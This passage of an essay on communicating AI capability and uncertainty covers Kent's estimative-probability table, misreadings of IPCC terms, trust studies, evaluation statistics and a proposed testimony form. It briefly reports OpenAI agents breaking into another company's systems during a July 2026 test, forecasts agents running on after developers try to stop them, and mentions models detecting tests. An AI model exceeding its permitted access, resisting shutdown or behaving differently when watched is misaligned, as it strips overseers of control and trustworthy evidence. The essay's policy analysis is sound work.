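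One way to separate the two effects is to ask which proposals would still make sense to someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely. Liability for damage by agents, prompt reporting of incidents and proper access for investigators all would, because the July record is enough to justify them. Independent testing of models inside companies would too. For these measures, the warnings mainly affected timing, and the argument that they distorted the debate is weak.

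A ban on superintelligence is harder to justify because its value depends on risk estimates like Hubinger's, which nobody can test for accuracy and which vary enormously among informed people. If Hubinger is right, a ban could be worth great sacrifices, and Congress did far too little in autumn 2026. If the true risk is one in a million, Sanders and Casar were asking the country to give up a great deal for almost no benefit. Neither Cruz's suspicions about corporate motives nor Coxon's sincerity helps determine which estimate is closer to the truth.

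People who dismiss the danger have to meet the same standard. One can look at the July evidence and conclude that extinction is unlikely, but "hoax" is a poor word for a danger whose early signs included a break-in that OpenAI itself acknowledged. It is unclear whether the word affected policy, because Trump already preferred voluntary commitments and feared losing to China before Coxon resigned. He might well have chosen the same policy even if he had taken the warnings seriously.

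## Ways to communicate AI capability and uncertainty accurately

In autumn 2026, people who warned about AI and people who dismissed the warnings often used words such as "could" and "hoax", which left listeners to guess how likely the speaker thought the danger was. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists had faced the same problem decades earlier, and psychologists have since tested some of their solutions.

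### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies advised the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds its writers had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled that this troubled him more than the planner's misreading did.

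Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a table of odds. They started with 11 expressions but settled on five because they decided their evidence was too rough for finer distinctions. "Almost certain" covered 87% to 99%, "probable" 63% to 87%, "probably not" 20% to 40%, and "almost certainly not" 2% to 12%. The table therefore had no expression for a 15% chance, which would be awkward in a debate where several researchers put the chance of catastrophe at "more than 10%".

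Kent reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He accepted "could" as a synonym, but noticed that analysts also used it to say that a country had the capability to do something, even with no sign that it was doing so. People use "could" in both ways about AI. "AI could shut down a power station" may mean that a system has the necessary skill, or that the speaker thinks it might happen, and a legislator needs to know which.

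Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought his precision was bogus, and he never got the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. American intelligence agencies eventually adopted a standard that assigns percentage ranges to seven expressions.

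### How readers misread "likely"

Several organisations now publish scales like Kent's, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. A comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* and the American standard show that these scales define a common word differently.

| Scale | Term | Intended chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kent's table | Probable | 63–87% |
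| US intelligence standard | Likely | 55–80% |
| NATO | Likely | 60–90% |
| European Food Safety Authority | Likely | 66–90% |
| IPCC | Likely | 66–100% |

The IPCC's categories overlap. Its "very likely" starts at 90%, but an event with a 95% chance also counts as "likely".

David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the IPCC's reports and asked what probability the IPCC meant. One sentence said that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. According to Fordham Now, his university's news site, only a small minority gave a figure above 90%, as the IPCC intended, and most people thought it meant around 70%. The pattern held across 24 countries. In an earlier American study, readers on average took "unlikely" to mean 44% and "likely" to mean 54%. The IPCC meant less than 33% and more than 66%, so readers saw a much smaller difference between the two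 terms than it intended.

Budescu's team then tried putting the numbers in brackets beside the words. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results. In the American study, 21% of readers' best guesses fell within the IPCC's range when they saw only the words. The IPCC's conversion table did not help (19%), but numbers in brackets raised the figure to 30%. In a later study, the figure was 27% with a link to the table and 40% with numbers in brackets. Readers opened the link only about one time in eight.

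Wintle and colleagues ran their own test with 924 people, about half of them Australian, using sentences from American intelligence reports. Participants gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the writers meant, and the researchers measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. For example, if the official range is 5–20% and a reader says 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they span, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw no numbers and 66% for people who saw them in brackets. It was about 40% both for people offered a link to a table and for people offered a pop-up note, and fewer than half of each group used what they were offered.

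The improvement was much larger than in Budescu's experiments, probably in part because the intelligence categories don't overlap. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews this research and notes consistent criticism of using probability words alone. Budescu (2016) also advised the IPCC to let authors give a narrower range when their data support one, such as "likely (65%–75%)".

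Experts misread each other too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. An 8% chance of being buried is high for a skier, which may be why that forecaster would call it "likely". AI researchers who consider a 10% chance of extinction "ridiculously high" may use words the same way, and a senator could easily think they mean that extinction is probable.

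### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

A witness may avoid giving a range for fear of seeming incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) used four online experiments with 4,249 participants to test whether this fear is justified. In the first, some people read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

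People rated their trust in the figure at 4.52 on a seven-point scale when they saw the single figure, 4.31 when they saw the range, and 3.51 when they read the vague sentence. The difference between the first two ratings could be due to chance. In a later experiment, the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it didn't make people think the figure was uncertain either.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They used an estimate that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range from 10% to 34%. The table gives the changes, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw no mention of uncertainty.

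| | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments: trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments: trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries: trust in the number | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries: trust in the source | No clear change | −0.09 |

Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since an uncertain figure deserves less trust than an exact one. The communicator's reputation hardly suffered when the uncertainty was given as a range. Van der Bles and colleagues found the same outside the laboratory, when BBC News showed readers different versions of a live article on unemployment. Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, those who had seen a range trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as those who had not.

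These were facts about the present, whereas the AI debate is mostly about the future. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, some of the 2,309 British participants read a forecast of about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day for the following week. Adding a very wide range, from 371 to 1,081, did not lower trust in the forecast or the forecasters. But a week is much easier to forecast than a decade, and epidemiologists would soon know how accurate their forecast was.

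Later research has mostly also found that being honest about uncertainty reduces trust little, if at all. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies detected no change. But most of them used fictitious communicators, and only seven had no major design flaws.

The average may also conceal different reactions to different kinds of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (−0.12). This matters for AI because much of the uncertainty about loss of control is disagreement among experts. The listener's opinions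 could matter too. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) proposed that people trust a source less for admitting uncertainty when the evidence supports what they already believe. If so, a sceptic who hedges would lose the most trust among fellow sceptics. But Van der Bles and colleagues found no influence of prior attitudes in an experiment on immigration figures.

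Admitting uncertainty is most useful when a claim later turns out to be wrong. In an experiment with 800 people, a fictitious health authority announced that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and the evidence later changed. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, found that the authority lost less trust if it had said at the start that it was uncertain. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result for a government representative who announced that vaccines worked less well than previously stated. Anyone who makes confident statements about what AI can't do also risks losing trust, since several such statements have been proven wrong within a year.

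### Reports, tests and forecasts about AI

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. About 100 experts write it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of some 30 governments. The second edition, published in February 2026, calls AI systems' abilities "jagged" because the same systems achieve impressive results, such as gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, but fail at some simple tasks. On loss of control, it says that systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities but were getting better at relevant ones, and that experts disagree widely about the likelihood.

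This is much fairer to the evidence than either of the two framings. But describing the disagreement in words has the weakness Kent discovered in 1951. A minister who reads that some experts consider a scenario implausible can't tell whether they mean 5% or one in a million, and the difference could determine whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile. The writers could ask each contributor for a probability and publish all the answers, without requiring agreement on one figure. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after the second edition, so a yearly report also needs updates between editions. Bengio's team has published such updates before.

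Evaluators, who test what AI models can do, can describe the same result with several accurate figures. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 80% of independent attempts. An evaluator who allows four attempts and counts any success will report 99.8% (1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.998). One who requires all four to succeed will report 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The first figure is relevant to a hacker who can keep trying until something works, and the second to a hospital that needs the right dose every time. A headline that gives only one of them will make the model look either nearly perfect or unreliable.

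Good evaluators state the success rate they require, as METR does with its time horizons, or report more than one, as Kelly and colleagues did for Humanity's First Exam. They also need to say how many attempts the model had and what tools it could use. If a model fails a hacking task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). "It failed 20 attempts with these tools" is therefore more accurate than "the model can't do it." Even that could mislead if the model had detected the test and behaved differently.

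Published AI forecasts come closest to what Kent wanted, since they give probabilities that anyone can later check with the Brier score. They work only if everyone can agree on whether the event happened. Forecasters can reduce disputes by naming a judge in advance and writing down how to treat likely borderline cases, such as a government restricting a model that has already been released.

### Giving legislators better information

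Congress set up its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1974 to give members independent analysis of new technology. The office studied subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. Polygraphs raise much the same questions as AI models about how often they are right, on whom and under what conditions. The Republican majority under House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed the office in 1995.

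Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, calls for Congress to rebuild the old office and points out that six large technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 357 lobbyists. The article is an opinion piece, and it doesn't demonstrate its claim that the old office was "a resounding success". But the case for giving legislators advisers who don't work for the industry is strong, particularly since legislators with more staff engaged more with the emails in Schiff and Schiff's experiment.

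A revived office would need to work faster than a conventional research institute, because an 18-month study of AI agents would describe systems that companies had already replaced. Short, dated assessments that staff revised every few months would suit the subject better. The office would also need protection from the first one's fate, because an office that tells the majority party something unwelcome can lose its budget. Congress already has a partial substitute in the technology assessment team that its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, set up in 2019. Expanding that team might be easier than starting again.

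Giving members and staff access to current tools would be cheaper still, and it would correct the impression that AI is just the summaries above Google's search results. But a demonstration shows only that a system can do a task once, and the organisers may have picked examples that work, as happened in the 1954 translation demonstration. Members could guard against this by choosing the tasks themselves, running each one several times and recording the failures. They would still need outside evaluators to describe unreleased models.

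The important question about incidents such as the July break-in is who decides what investigators see. METR could examine only one incident, and nobody can tell from even an excellent account of it how typical it was. An official investigator with the power to demand records and choose cases could establish how often agents do such things, which no witness in the autumn hearings could say. Companies would reasonably want their trade secrets protected, and the investigator would have to withhold details that could help other attackers.

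### A form for claims about AI

Congress could also ask witnesses to state their claims in a standard way. Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, argue that legislators should name the technology, the setting and the harm instead of talking about "AI", just as nobody applies the same rules to children's bicycles and airliners. Their advice suits hiring software and therapy chatbots. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may do something its developer never planned in a setting nobody foresaw. For such systems, a witness also needs to say what the model can do and how reliably.

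The table applies such a form to a deflationary claim and an inflationary one. The evidence is real, but the probabilities are only examples of what a speaker might say.

| | "It's just autocomplete" | "AI is out of control" |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Answering questions that most people find easy | Breaking into a company outside the test |
| Conditions | The five best of 18 models in late 2026, on questions that some model had already failed | About 10,000 OpenAI agents in an internal test in July 2026, with reduced safeguards |
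| Reliability | 96–98% on a single try, but about 86% when every answer in a set of 16 had to be right | Unknown, because one incident doesn't give a rate |
| Probability | 70% that no model will reach 99% on the stricter measure | 15% that some agents will keep running on outside computers for a week after their developer tries to stop them |
| Date | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| Evidence | Humanity's First Exam | The investigation by METR and Redwood Research |
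| What would change the speaker's mind | A score above 99% on new questions of the same kind | Two years of shutdown drills, watched by outsiders, in which every agent stops |

In a hearing, the sceptic could say, "The best models still get easy questions wrong too often to decide benefit claims on their own, and there is a 70% chance that they won't reach 99% on this test by the end of 2027." The worried witness could say, "In July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and I think there is a 15% chance that by the end of 2028 some agents will keep running for a week after their developer tries to stop them."

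A legislator could believe both of the new statements, although the original slogans seem to contradict each other. The sceptic's version no longer implies that AI is harmless, because a system that makes mistakes on easy questions can still break into a computer if it gets enough attempts. The worried witness's version no longer implies that disaster is certain. Its reliability row is marked "unknown", so a senator could ask OpenAI how many similar tests had ended without a break-in.

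The two forecasts would show which speaker better predicted the next step, and would make it harder for either to claim afterwards to have been right all along. They would not settle the larger argument, because agents could keep running for a week without humanity being about to lose control, and models could reach 99% without understanding anything.

Witnesses can fill in such a form truthfully and still mislead by picking an ability that suits their case. A committee could prevent this by choosing the abilities and events itself and putting the same questions to every witness. Witnesses would then have less reason to answer "I don't know", the answer Morgan Dwyer gave in New York. The form should still allow that answer if the witness explains why an estimate is impossible. Kent made a similar allowance when he kept the word "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate.

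### Objections to calibrated statements

Campaigners may object that careful statements about uncertainty don't move people to act, and some evidence supports them. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that stories significantly raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while statistics worked only under some conditions. But state legislators in Schiff and Schiff's experiment responded to facts about as much as to stories, so they may be a better audience for careful statements than the public is. Speakers can also combine the two. For example, a witness can describe Robert Williams's wrongful arrest and then say how often facial recognition picks the wrong person.

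The charge of false precision is more serious, and Kent responded to it by cutting his table from 11 levels to five. If a witness puts the probability of civilisation ending at 17%, listeners may assume that somebody calculated it. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts were reluctant to add numbers to their reports for this reason. Between 2004 and 2011, the unit used scores out of ten, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts got used to the scores and paid more attention to their judgements. Wintle and colleagues also cite evidence that forecasters of similar events can usefully distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, more than most people can express in words.

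Even a rough probability can be enough for a decision, whereas the word "unlikely" is too vague to show whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. It is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is above 1%, so a witness who can only say "somewhere between 2% and 20%" has given legislators enough to justify it. If the measure cost $10 billion, the chance would have to be above 10%. The same estimate would not settle the matter, but legislators would know that a better one was worth paying for.

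Research also supports the critics' view that cautious wording can hide a danger. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people that compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small probability". Readers of both thought the chance was roughly 15% to 20%. But when asked to complete a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those who read that it was "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 43% of those who read that there was a small probability. In the same experiment, 53% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 26% for "a small probability".

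Calling a good outcome "likely" also drew attention away from the danger, while a plain range of 10–33% drew attention to it. This is a reason to be wary of the House of Lords committee's conclusion that it was "highly likely" that no threat to human existence would emerge within ten years. Giving the remaining chance as a number would have made the conclusion harder to read as an all-clear. However, the wording may not affect how worried people feel. In one experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, concern was about the same for every version.

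Scientists can also hide a danger by waiting too long to report it. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* recommends that the IPCC routinely use "more likely than not", the standard that courts apply in civil cases, instead of reserving its main conclusions for stronger evidence. The same argument applies to AI evaluators who say nothing about a possible ability until they have proved it. They could report a 60% chance that a model can do something dangerous, label it "more likely than not", and let legislators decide whether that is enough to act on. Legislators may mistake that phrase for proof, so evaluators need to keep the number beside it.

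Speakers may know all this and exaggerate anyway, because they benefit from it. Herbert Simon's career did not suffer from his failed predictions. Headlines favour the boldest sentence in a testimony, and that sentence may raise a company's share price. But Torres Vera's *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* describes a study in which researchers who disclosed the uncertainty in their own work seemed more objective, while people trusted the work less if an outside scientist raised the doubts. A witness who expects a hostile expert to testify next would therefore do well to mention the weaknesses first.

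Such a small gain in credibility won't outweigh a large financial interest. Committees could create a stronger incentive by keeping a public list of each witness's dated forecasts and their results, and reading it out before the witness testifies again. Companies might respond by having lawyers remove every number from their testimony, since a written estimate of danger could be used against them in a lawsuit like California's. Congress could protect good-faith estimates from being used this way, or it could ask independent forecasters the same questions and publish their answers, noting where the company gave none.
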